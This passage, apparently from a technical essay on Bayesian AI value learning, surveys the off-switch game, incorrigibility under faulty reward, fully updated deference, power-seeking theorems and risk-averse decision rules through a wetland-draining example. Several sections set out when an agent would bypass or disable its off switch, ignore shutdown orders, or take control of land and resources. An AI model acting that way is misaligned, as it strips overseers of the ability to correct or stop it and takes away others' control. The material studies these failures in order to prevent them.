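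Huang and colleagues didn't compare the models with real travelers, so they can't say which was most accurate. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) does compare two models with real people, and shows that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5 points of people's answers on partly different sets of questions. Designers therefore can't assume that a model that does well on one topic will do well on another.

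### Measuring a prior from the model's answers

A model may give one probability when asked for it and behave as if it held another. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to measure the prior that a model uses in its predictions. Their method comes from experiments on people. To find GPT-4's prior over men's lifespans, they did the following:

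1. Tell the model the current age of a random man, and have it predict how long he will live.
2. Draw a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan.
3. Give the model the new age and repeat.

Let $h$ be the lifespan and $d$ the current age. If the model draws each prediction from its posterior, $P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)P(h)$, this procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a joint distribution. After enough rounds, the predictions follow the prior $P(h)$ and no longer depend on the first age.

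Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity, and most chains settled within ten rounds. GPT-4's priors for lifespans, film earnings and baking times resembled people's, although the researchers could only compare them by eye with published graphs. The main difference was in the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate and GPT-4 judged more accurately.

The same method could measure a model's prior on $U_2$. In each round, an experimenter shows the model a landowner's decision to protect or clear a marsh and asks which candidate utility function the landowner holds. The experimenter then generates the next round's decision from the candidate the model named, with a 75 percent chance of protection under $U_2$ and 25 percent under $U_1$. If the model has a prior of 5 percent on $U_2$ and samples its answers from its posterior, it will name $U_2$ in 5 percent of rounds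 in the long run.

However, the result is wrong if the model doesn't sample. Seeing a protected marsh raises the probability of $U_2$ from 5 percent to only 14 percent, so a model that always names the more probable candidate would never name $U_2$, and the designers would measure a prior of zero for it. They would measure 50 percent if the model named whichever candidate best fits the latest decision, regardless of its prior.

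Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a real case of this problem. Zhu and Griffiths had asked GPT-4 to predict coin flips, and its chains ended near all heads or all tails, as people's do. Cui and Yu showed that repeating the latest proportion of heads would produce the same pattern, without any belief that coins are biased. GPT-4o mini behaved much like this, with chains that ended at all heads about as often as expected from the starting proportion of heads. If the chains had revealed a true prior, their results wouldn't have depended on the start. All the models they tested passed the same check on lifespans.

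Cui and Yu recommend running the chains from different starting points and comparing the results. A model that fails this check isn't sampling from a posterior, but passing doesn't prove that it is. Both faulty models in the wetland example would pass, since one always ends at zero and the other at 50 percent. Repeating a single prompt would expose them. After a protected marsh, the model that samples from the posterior would name $U_2$ about 14 percent of the time, while the first faulty model would never name it and the second always would.

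A model may also have no single prior to find, because its probabilities for each variable may not fit any one joint distribution. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) describes a related method that repeatedly changes one variable while holding the others fixed. If the probabilities don't fit one joint distribution, the method settles on a compromise between them. None of these three papers measured a prior over preferences.

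### Whether pretraining already supplies human values

In *Alignment by Default* (2020), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a system that learns to predict enough data about the world may form a concept of human values, because people's values help explain what they do. Later training with imperfect human feedback might then make the system use this concept, since it would explain much of the feedback. Wentworth did not consider this certain. If the system also has a good model of how people give feedback, it may learn to pursue favorable feedback instead. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued from GPT-4's sensible answers to everyday moral questions that specifying human values may be easier than some researchers had expected.

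*SimBench* gives this argument some support. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Models seem to get better at predicting people as their general knowledge improves.

For a Bayesian value learner, the argument mainly addresses whether the true utility function is among the candidates, and doesn't establish that it gets enough weight. Suppose designers weight candidates by how few bits it takes to point to each concept inside a trained network. Valuing wildlife might then take far fewer bits to specify than it would in a program written from scratch. But as with any simplicity prior, the learner still drains the wetland at once if $U_2$ takes seven more bits than $U_1$, even when the model can write a good essay about wildlife.

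*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) repeats another criticism, that training text comes from a highly selected group of people who write in public and then choose what to write. If conservationists write more than farmers, a model may overstate support for the wetland. If the people who depend on the marsh rarely write, the model may miss their interests altogether.

People have also written little about new topics. In Pew's study, 25 percent of Americans said they had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 3 percent of their twins. The model also made large errors about people's views on the effects of data centers. Irreversible decisions often involve new technology, so a language model may have the least evidence about people's preferences for the decisions in which the learner most needs it.

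### Which errors evidence corrects in time

If the real share of people who hold $U_2$ is 40 percent and the model puts it at 5 percent, the learner still waits and finds out what its user wants, so the error does no harm. An overestimate does little harm. If the real share is 0.1 percent and the model estimates 5 percent, waiting loses about 0.9 on average. But if the real share is 5 percent and the model estimates 0.5 percent, the learner drains the wetland before any evidence arrives, even for the one user in 20 who holds $U_2$, and loses about 4 on average compared with waiting.

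Evidence can make the learner's estimate of people's preferences less accurate if the language model also supplies the likelihood. In Pew's study, 98 percent of the twins but only 52 percent of people identified freedom of the press as a First Amendment right. A model with this bias may assume that landowners know what lives in their ponds. If a landowner drains a pond without knowing that wildlife lives there, the learner will then conclude that the landowner doesn't value wildlife. Explicit Bayesian updating, which Handa and colleagues and Gelpí and colleagues used, doesn't correct a wrong likelihood.

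Designers can correct some errors before the learner acts by asking a small number of real people. Suppose the model puts $U_2$ at 0.5 percent, but 3 of 60 randomly chosen residents say they would keep the wetland for its wildlife. If the designers count the model's estimate as equal to answers from $n$ residents, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{0.005\,n + 3}{n + 60}$$

The learner waits unless $n$ is more than about 490. Pew's results suggest a much lower number. On a question that divides people evenly, a random poll of 11 people would have an average error of 12 points. The comparison is rough because the twins' errors weren't random and rare views behave differently from evenly split ones. With $n = 11$, the combined estimate is 4.3 percent, and even one resident out of 60 would be enough to make the learner wait.

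If 5 percent of residents hold $U_2$, a sample of 60 still has about a 5 percent chance of including none of them. The answers also depend on the questions, because residents, like the language model, may mention wildlife only if the designers ask what they could lose if someone drained the wetland.

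## What a broad prior makes the agent do first

If a prior of 0.5 percent on $U_2$ leads to the loss of the wetland, designers can follow the common advice to spread the probability more widely, but this doesn't make a value learner passive. At $p = 0.5$, the wetland learner won't drain yet, but it would accept any loss smaller than 4.5 to find out which candidate is true. At $p = 0.2$, as an earlier section showed, if waiting taught it nothing, it would destroy a tenth of the wetland to find out. A broad prior makes both evidence and the ability to act on it later valuable. Depending on where the evidence comes from, the learner may ask a person for permission or prevent that person from switching it off.

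### Letting a person decide

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action whose utility to a person, $U$, only the person knows. It has three choices, with these payoffs:

| Robot's choice | Person presses the switch | Person lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | $U$ | $U$ |
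| Propose the action and wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person presses the switch only when $U$ is negative. The robot therefore loses nothing by waiting, because she stops it only when stopping is better. Its incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. It has the same form as quasi-option value.

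In the wetland example, $U$ is 10 or −100, and the incentive $\Delta$ is the smaller of $100p$ and $10(1-p)$. It is 5 at $p = 0.05$ but only 0.5 at $p = 0.005$. In the earlier version with a Gaussian prior over the effect on wildlife, the incentive is 3.96 for a standard deviation of 20 and 0.04 for a standard deviation of 5. The learner defers at any $p$ above zero because the answer comes without delay in this game. If the answer takes one period, the game becomes the original wetland example, and the learner drains at once if $p$ is below 0.0099.

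The agent also defers only if the person's choice depends on $U$. If something random, such as lightning, triggered the switch, waiting would be worth a weighted average of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0, which is never more than the larger of the two.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They model a person's mistakes with the formula for human choice from the letters example, so in their model she rarely errs when much is at stake. With $\beta = 0.1$, she would stop a useful draining 27 percent of the time but allow a harmful one only about once in 22,000.

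| $p$ | Drain at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −12 | 8 | 5.85 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 6.94 |
| 0.005 | 9.45 | 9.95 | 7.27 |

At $p = 0.005$, the learner bypasses a person who would almost certainly have saved the wetland, because it expects her to be too cautious. It defers to her only if $p$ is above about 0.026.

If the robot's belief about $U$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive becomes

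$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the robot continue, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decision tracks the utility. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

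Designers can strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but the robot then does less useful work. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the robot learns what the person wants. She first sends it a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The robot infers a distribution over her utility function, then decides whether to carry out a new option, keep the status quo or defer to her. Noise affects both her message and her final decision, so she may choose wrongly between options she values about equally.

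They prove that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a person who makes such errors. Uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient, because the errors may still outweigh it. If communication has a downside, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational person, since it would gain nothing by asking her.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that kept a distribution over utility functions sometimes deferred, and crude approximations of the posterior led to nearly the same decisions as a more accurate one. A learner that gets one reward program from a language model and treats it as certain is in the same position as the robot that kept only its best estimate.

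Benavoli and colleagues interpret a failure to defer as disabling the off switch. This is a strong reading, because a robot can also fail to defer by keeping the status quo, which would be harmless for the wetland. They also assume that the robot and the person both know the correct prior. They consider this unlikely in practice and leave the effect of other priors to future work.

### Errors that remove the reason to obey

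*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance game described earlier. In Carey's games, the reward depends on a number $\theta$ that only the person knows, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, so the risky action gains 2 if $\theta = 0$ and loses 50 if $\theta = 1$.

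The robot has the correct prior over $\theta$, but there is a 10 percent chance that a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. A faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action regardless of the person's orders or its own beliefs about $\theta$. This causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of all games, and even with the best possible orders the game is worth about −1 on average.

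Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0, before the risky action takes effect. The faulty robot ignores the order because it expects at least 2 from continuing. If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can tell the robot to take the safe action and then to shut down. A working robot earns 1 before the shutdown order matters, and a faulty one shuts down and earns 0, so the average is 0.9.

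The hard-coding stops helping if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the person can't give the order. A faulty robot takes that route. Carey tries two remedies:

- The designers give the robot a large reward for shutting down. Robots without the error then shut down too, and the game is worth 0.
- They compensate the robot with whatever it would have expected to earn by continuing, an idea of Armstrong's called utility indifference. The faulty robot then accepts the shutdown if avoiding the switch involves a small loss. It avoids the switch if doing so brings a small gain, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

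The same error would defeat a broad prior in the wetland example. Suppose the designers put equal weight on $U_1$ and $U_2$, but record the effect of draining under $U_2$ as +100. The learner is as uncertain as possible about which candidate is true, but draining is best under both, so it can only interpret an order to stop as a mistake.

Carey traces the failure to the earlier theorems' assumption that the robot's posterior is correct. If the reward function or prior is faulty, the posterior may not approach the truth, and disobedience can reduce the true reward. His games don't show how common such errors would be. His results also depend on the numbers he chose, since the version without a shutdown order would be worth playing if fewer than about 6 percent of robots had the error. But an off switch is meant to work when other safeguards have failed, so Carey prefers one that relies on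 a single small, verified piece of code rather than on the whole prior being right.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Even a learner with an accurate prior may disable its off switch if it has another way to learn. Suppose $p = 0.2$ and the person has $\beta = 0.1$, so deferring is worth 5.85. Suppose the learner can also disable the switch, watch people for one period and find out for certain which candidate is true. This is worth 7.2, so the learner disables the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective, and they say that a robot with other sources might use this same strategy.

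Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, generalized the point into an objection he calls the problem of fully updated deference. A learner defers because a person knows something about its goal that it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it no longer has a reason to defer. If it expects to reach that stage, it also has a reason to avoid being shut down first, because by then it will be able to pursue its goal better than people could.

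In the wetland case this does no harm, because the learner ends up knowing the truth and drains only if $U_1$ is true. A prior is dangerous when it leads to the wrong conclusion even after all the evidence is in. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which explains the dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. This AI would be uncertain, and willing to learn, only about the color.

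The most direct reply is that the objection doesn't apply if the prior is good. A learner that gives the true utility function enough weight and interprets the evidence correctly will end up wanting what people want, so people will have no reason to switch it off. Yudkowsky agrees, but argues that nobody knows how to write such a prior, and that people need the switch in case the designers got the prior wrong. The two sides differ mainly over how likely designers are to get it right. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* points out that even a permanently misaligned agent would want to know what people value, so a learner's eagerness to study people wouldn't settle the disagreement.

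Another reply is that people may know facts the learner doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows a person's utility function exactly could still choose a course of action that the person knows to be disastrous. For example, the learner may know that people value rare birds but not that some nest in this wetland. It therefore has a reason to listen to people even after it has finished learning their values. However, it would usually do better to get the missing fact and continue than to be switched off.

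Yudkowsky argues that designers would not change the learner's behavior by keeping it permanently uncertain. If no evidence can resolve the uncertainty, the learner maximizes the average of the remaining candidates as if it were one fixed utility function. People's pressing the switch tells the learner nothing about which candidate is true if their behavior in general provides no evidence about it.

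Yudkowsky leaves the problem open but suggests that a solution might require a learner that can regard its own way of updating as flawed. Such a learner would treat an attempt to shut it down as a sign that its conclusions will still be wrong after it has considered the attempt. An ordinary Bayesian learner updates on the attempt and then trusts the result.

### Keeping its own options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that many goals favor keeping options open. Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to permanent shutdown. The right path leads to three rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them forever. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so it heads for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward.

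If four different rewards are assigned to the four states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the assignments, and going right is best in the other three quarters. With 1,000 rooms, going right is best in 1,000 of every 1,001 assignments. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they say that "most" reward functions favor an action. If a reward function favors shutdown, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favor staying on as favor shutdown.

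The result requires a symmetry in the environment. The larger set of end states must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Neither set can overlap with the agent's remaining end states. If the agent discounts the future, Turner and colleagues require a stricter condition, that the set of all possible futures after one action contains a copy of the set after the other. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe.

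Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example. If the player runs into a ghost, the game ends, but if it stays alive, it can reach thousands of other end states. Most reward functions on those states favor staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximize average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They acknowledge that designers don't choose reward functions at random, so the number of reward functions that favor staying alive doesn't give the probability that a particular system will behave this way.

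These theorems concern agents that know their reward function, so they don't carry over directly to an agent that averages over many reward functions. Suppose a value learner at the fork has a very broad prior, under which the reward of each end state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If it can't learn more, every end state, including shutdown, has an expected reward of 0.5, so it has no preference between the paths, and uncertainty alone doesn't make it keep its options open.

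If it expects to learn the true rewards after choosing a path, the right path is worth 0.75, the average highest value of three random draws, while shutdown is still worth 0.5. This calculation is closely related to Turner and colleagues' measure of power:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the most that an agent who knows $R$ can achieve from state $s$. A value learner that will find out $R$ when it reaches $s$ values that state at $\mathbb{E}_R[V^*_R(s)]$, with its own prior as the distribution. Apart from the reward of the state itself, it therefore maximizes its power in this sense. This depends on the prior, though not on a symmetry. A learner that considers shutdown very valuable would therefore still choose it.

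This can protect the wetland, because a learner that hasn't drained it can still drain it or keep it. Turner and colleagues likewise expect that optimal policies will tend not to break a vase immediately. But POWER measures only the agent's own options. The learner could expand those by taking control of the land around the wetland, which would let it carry out whatever it later finds to be right but would take away the farmers' say over the land.

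If taking the land gains 2 under every candidate on the list, the learner takes it at once, however evenly it divides its probability among them. Now suppose the list also includes a candidate that counts the farmers' permanent loss of control as −100, and that waiting a period would show whether this candidate is true. By the earlier formula for acting at once, the learner still takes the land without waiting if the odds on that candidate are below 1 to 500. Preserving other people's options is therefore a separate goal from preserving its own, and the prior has to include it.

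Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. In a world with plenty of land, the learner might gain options without taking anyone else's.

### Ranking deference above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that no single reward function can make an agent reliably correctable in every environment. His standard for correctability comes from earlier work by Soares and colleagues. An agent should shut down on request, avoid preventing or causing its own shutdown, ensure that any agents it creates also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

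His proposition concerns agents that maximize one discounted stream of reward in environments with three features. Shutting down gives zero reward forever, a tampering action permanently replaces all rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one, and some catastrophic states have positive reward. The agent resists shutdown whenever it expects more than zero reward from continuing. It tampers because no other action yields as much reward. It enters a catastrophic state if that is the only way to get a large enough reward.

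These premises largely determine the result, and they don't all fit a value learner. Under Dewey's rule, the learner uses its present utility function to score a future in which it has altered its rewards, so the larger reward gives it no reason to alter them. The argument about catastrophe assumes that the reward function already has the wrong sign for the worst outcomes, an error like the one in Carey's games. The point about shutdown applies to a value learner only when its own estimate favors continuing.

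Nayebi's alternative scores five things separately, in this order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The irreversibility score adapts attainable utility preservation, which is covered two sections later. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. As a result, every optimal policy in a one-round game waits for the person's decision, whatever the agent believes about $U$, so the wetland learner would wait even at $p = 0$.

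This also avoids a complication in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the robot and the person each see only part of the situation. As Nayebi notes, giving the person more information can make an ordinary robot less willing to wait, because waiting itself gives her information, but his agent waits regardless.

Waiting helps only if the overseer makes good decisions. Nayebi gives an example of an agent that meets the standard but does harm because its overseer approves everything. His guarantee of benefit therefore assumes that the overseer shuts the agent down whenever she expects continuing to be worse than stopping.

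He extends the result to many rounds and to scores the agent has learned imperfectly, giving an upper bound on the probability of failure. The bound grows very quickly with the number of rounds. At a discount factor of 0.9, summing over 100 rounds multiplies the error term by about 340,000, so the bound is almost uninformative unless the scores and the planning are extremely accurate.

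## Planning for the worst utility function still thought possible

A learner that ranks deference above its task protects the wetland only if its overseer decides well. Designers can also change how the learner combines its candidate utility functions. At $p = 0.005$, Dewey's rule counts a loss of 100 under $U_2$ as an expected loss of 0.5, which isn't enough to stop the draining. Some conservative action rules give more weight to the candidates under which an action causes a loss.

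### Four rules

Each of these rules replaces the average over candidates:

- *Worst case.* The learner scores each option by the lowest utility that any candidate assigns to it, and chooses the option with the highest score.
- *Minimax regret.* An option's regret under a candidate is how far it falls short of the best option under that candidate. The learner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.
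- *Conditional value at risk (CVaR).* The learner scores each option by its average utility over the worst outcomes, here the worst 5 percent of the probability.
- *Worst case over a 95 percent set.* The learner collects candidates, starting with the most probable, until they hold at least 95 percent of the probability. It then applies the worst-case rule to those candidates only. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, covered in a later section, uses a set of this kind.

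Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a formula for CVaR that also works for a short list of candidates:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma \left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\sigma - X,\, 0)\big]\right)$$

Here $X$ is the option's utility and $\alpha$ is 0.95. For draining at $p = 0.005$, the maximum is at $\sigma = 10$, where the value is $10 - 20 \times 0.005 \times 110 = -1$.

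| Rule, at $p = 0.005$ | Drain now | Wait | Leave alone | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 9.45 | 8.955 | 0 | drains |
| Worst case | −100 | 0 | 0 | waits (tied) |
| Largest regret | 100 | 1 | 10 | waits |
| Mean of the worst 5% | −1 | 8.1 | 0 | waits |
| Worst case over the 95% set | 10 | 9 | 0 | drains |

Under the worst-case rule, waiting ties with never draining the wetland, so the learner waits only if it breaks the tie by comparing averages. If waiting lowered utility by even 0.01 under $U_2$, the learner would never drain the wetland for farmland. Minimax regret avoids this because never draining has a regret of 10 under $U_1$.

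For small $p$, taking the mean of the worst 5 percent has the same effect as multiplying the probability of $U_2$ by 20. The learner then drains at once only if $p$ is below 1 in 2,020, compared with 1 in 101 under expected utility. This gives designers more room for error, but the learner still drains if its prior on $U_2$ is low enough.

The 95 percent set leaves out $U_2$, because $U_1$ alone has a probability of 99.5 percent. It would leave out $U_2$ even at $p = 0.05$, where a learner that maximizes expected utility waits. For any $p$ between about 0.01 and 0.05, the pessimistic learner is therefore less careful than the expected-utility learner. Brown and colleagues raise a similar objection to value at risk, a measure that ignores any loss rarer than its cutoff. A 99.9 percent set would include $U_2$ at $p = 0.005$, but the designers need to know roughly how low their prior on the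 true candidate might be to choose that figure.

There is still a reason to drop improbable candidates. A learner that protects the wetland because of a candidate with a tiny prior will also keep protecting it after people have given overwhelming evidence against that candidate. Suppose the learner starts from even odds and every observation favors $U_1$ by 3 to 1. It becomes willing to drain the wetland without waiting for the full answer after three observations with the 95 percent set, five under expected utility and seven under CVaR. Under the worst-case and minimax regret rules, it never does, because noisy evidence can't bring $p$ to zero.

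If $U_2$ isn't on the list, the learner drains under all four rules, because none of the remaining candidates objects.

### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the worst-case rule to a robot whose designer has written down a reward function. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass, but forgets that it might encounter lava. An ordinary robot treats her reward as the definition of its goal and may drive through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward as evidence about what she wants, interpreted in light of the environment she had in mind.

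Suppose a reward function is a weighted sum of features. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w$ a candidate for the true weights, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature totals that a robot following $\tilde w$ would produce in her training environment. The likelihood assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behavior there:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}$$

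The number $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. The normalizing term $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

Since the training environment contains no lava, its lava total is zero, and every possible weight on lava explains Alice's choice equally well. The robot's posterior for that weight is therefore the same as its prior, even if it is nearly certain about the weight on grass.

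In the wetland example, suppose the designers state $U_1$ as the reward after testing it on dry fields. $U_1$ and $U_2$ lead to the same behavior on dry fields, so the statement is no evidence against $U_2$, and $p$ stays at 0.005. Now suppose the test site had included a wetland, with $\beta = 0.1$ and only these two rewards to choose from. Designers who held $U_2$ would state $U_1$ about once in 22,000 times, while designers who held $U_1$ would state it 73 percent of the time. The statement would then favor $U_1$ by about 16,000 to 1.

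Computing $Z(w)$ exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In the first, they use a random sample of rewards. In the second, they pretend that Alice gave $\beta$ demonstrations of the behavior her reward produces in training, then infer her goal from those demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning.

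Maximizing the average reward under this posterior could still lead the robot into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights $w_i$ from the posterior and choose the path $\xi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{s \in \xi}\, \min_i\; w_i \cdot \phi(s)$$

where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$. This takes a separate worst case at each step. They also tried one worst case for the whole path, which was less reliable because a single sample then had to include the worst value for every kind of terrain at once.

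A rare candidate may not be sampled, as with goals sampled from a language model. If the wetland learner draws 100 candidates and each draw has probability $p = 0.005$ of being $U_2$, there is a 61 percent chance that $U_2$ isn't among them, and the learner then drains the wetland. In this respect, the planner's method is closer to planning over the 95 percent set than to planning for the true worst case.

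### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grid maps with four kinds of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They compared how often the robot entered lava when it used inverse reward design and when it followed the stated reward literally.

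In the simpler tests, the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava, and inverse reward design reliably kept it out of the lava. In another test, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but on the test map one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its reward literally could go to these deceptive cells if they were closer. The robot using inverse reward design went to the target on which both sensors agreed, because it had no evidence about which sensor Alice meant her reward to follow.

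In the harder tests, the robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, with no separate feature for lava. The intended reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the designer fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. Lava produced unfamiliar numbers, and the formula gave them an arbitrary reward. Inverse reward design still steered the robot away from lava, because many other formulas would have worked equally well in training and some penalized lava heavily.

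This is encouraging for a learner whose designers forgot about wildlife, but the protection depends on how the learner represents the world. When the designer began by training a classifier to label each cell as target, dirt or grass, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target. The method also can't make up for missing features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot represented terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would come close to the true one.

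### Asking about reward functions

A robot that has identified what it doesn't know could ask about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the designer's single statement of the reward with a series of small choices. Suppose Alice adjusts the reward of a flight-booking program until it picks a \$7 nonstop flight. Because the program never chose a bad overnight flight, she forgets to penalize overnight flights, and it later buys one she doesn't want.

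The active version could offer her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would pick a \$6 overnight flight and the other an \$8 daytime flight. Neither is her best option, but choosing the second shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. Before each question, the program calculates how much each possible set of reward functions would reduce its uncertainty on average, and offers her the most informative set it finds.

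Mindermann and colleagues tested this by asking a simulated person 20 questions on a flight task and a navigation task with a million possible reward functions. In a smaller test, as few as five answers to randomly chosen questions with few options led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Large sets of options did better on the first question because they quickly identified the best behavior in training. With a misspecified prior, which assumed a linear reward when the true one wasn't linear, the program became confident and still made poor decisions.

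This method alone would not save the wetland. Questions about the training environment can't reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from it. The program also acts on the average reward after each answer, so its uncertainty about an unfamiliar feature doesn't make it careful.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses both problems. The robot collects environments it meets in use, a batch at a time, and a person answers the same question separately for each environment in the batch. Meanwhile, the robot penalizes uncertainty when it plans. It either takes the worst reward among 10 or 100 sampled reward functions, or takes the average of the sampled rewards and subtracts their variance multiplied by a coefficient.

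In simulations, the original active method came close to the best behavior after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. The batch version fully identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches, or about 40 when each batch introduced new features. This is less impressive than adapting to unforeseen features, because the robot's reward functions had a weight for each of these features from the start. The simulated person also knew the true reward exactly.

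While the robot was still uncertain, the careful planner earned much less than one that maximized the average. It tended to stay near its starting point, an effect Liampas calls "blindness to success". A coefficient of 1 worked better than 100 or either worst-case planner. The wetland example shows why the coefficient matters:

| Rule, at $p = 0.005$ | Drain now | Wait | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
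| Average minus variance | −50.7 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Average minus 100 times variance | −6,010 | −31.3 | 0 |

With a coefficient of 1, the learner waits, but with 100 it leaves the wetland alone for good, because the difference between gaining 9 and gaining nothing counts as risk even though waiting can't lead to a loss. Liampas adds that with a high enough coefficient an agent might choose a harmful action just because it is certain of the harm. With 100, the learner would rather accept a certain loss of 10 than wait.

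### Mixing the average with the worst outcomes

Brown and colleagues try to avoid such timidity by combining the average with CVaR. Their method, BROIL, maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X]$$

The objective is expected utility when $\lambda = 1$ and CVaR alone when $\lambda = 0$. For environments with a limited number of states and known dynamics, a linear program finds the best policy efficiently. In the wetland example with $p = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the learner waits unless $\lambda$ is above about 0.95, so even a small weight on CVaR is enough to make it wait.

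In one of Brown and colleagues' experiments, the agent had only a prior and no demonstrations, much like a value learner taking its first step. It had to decide when to replace parts in aging factory machines. Leaving a machine alone usually caused little damage, but the risk of a very large loss grew as the machine aged. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and set $\alpha$ to 0.99. The agent that maximized average performance never replaced anything. The agent with $\lambda = 0$ sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of four stages, and always in the last. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ removed much of the risk with a small loss in average performance.

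*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movements and unknown dynamics. In one task, a robot could take a shortcut through a region that was worth 5 on average but had a 5 percent chance of being worth −500. It took the shortcut at high values of $\lambda$ and a longer route at low ones. Relying on CVaR alone ($\lambda = 0$) made training unstable, and the policy for $\lambda = 0.2$ Pareto dominated the one for $\lambda = 0$.

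Another test is more like the wetland case. A robot arm learned from five comparisons of recorded movements, and none of the movements entered one region of the table. In new layouts, this region sometimes lay between the arm and its goal. The weight on entering it could be anywhere from −1 to 1, with an average slightly above zero.

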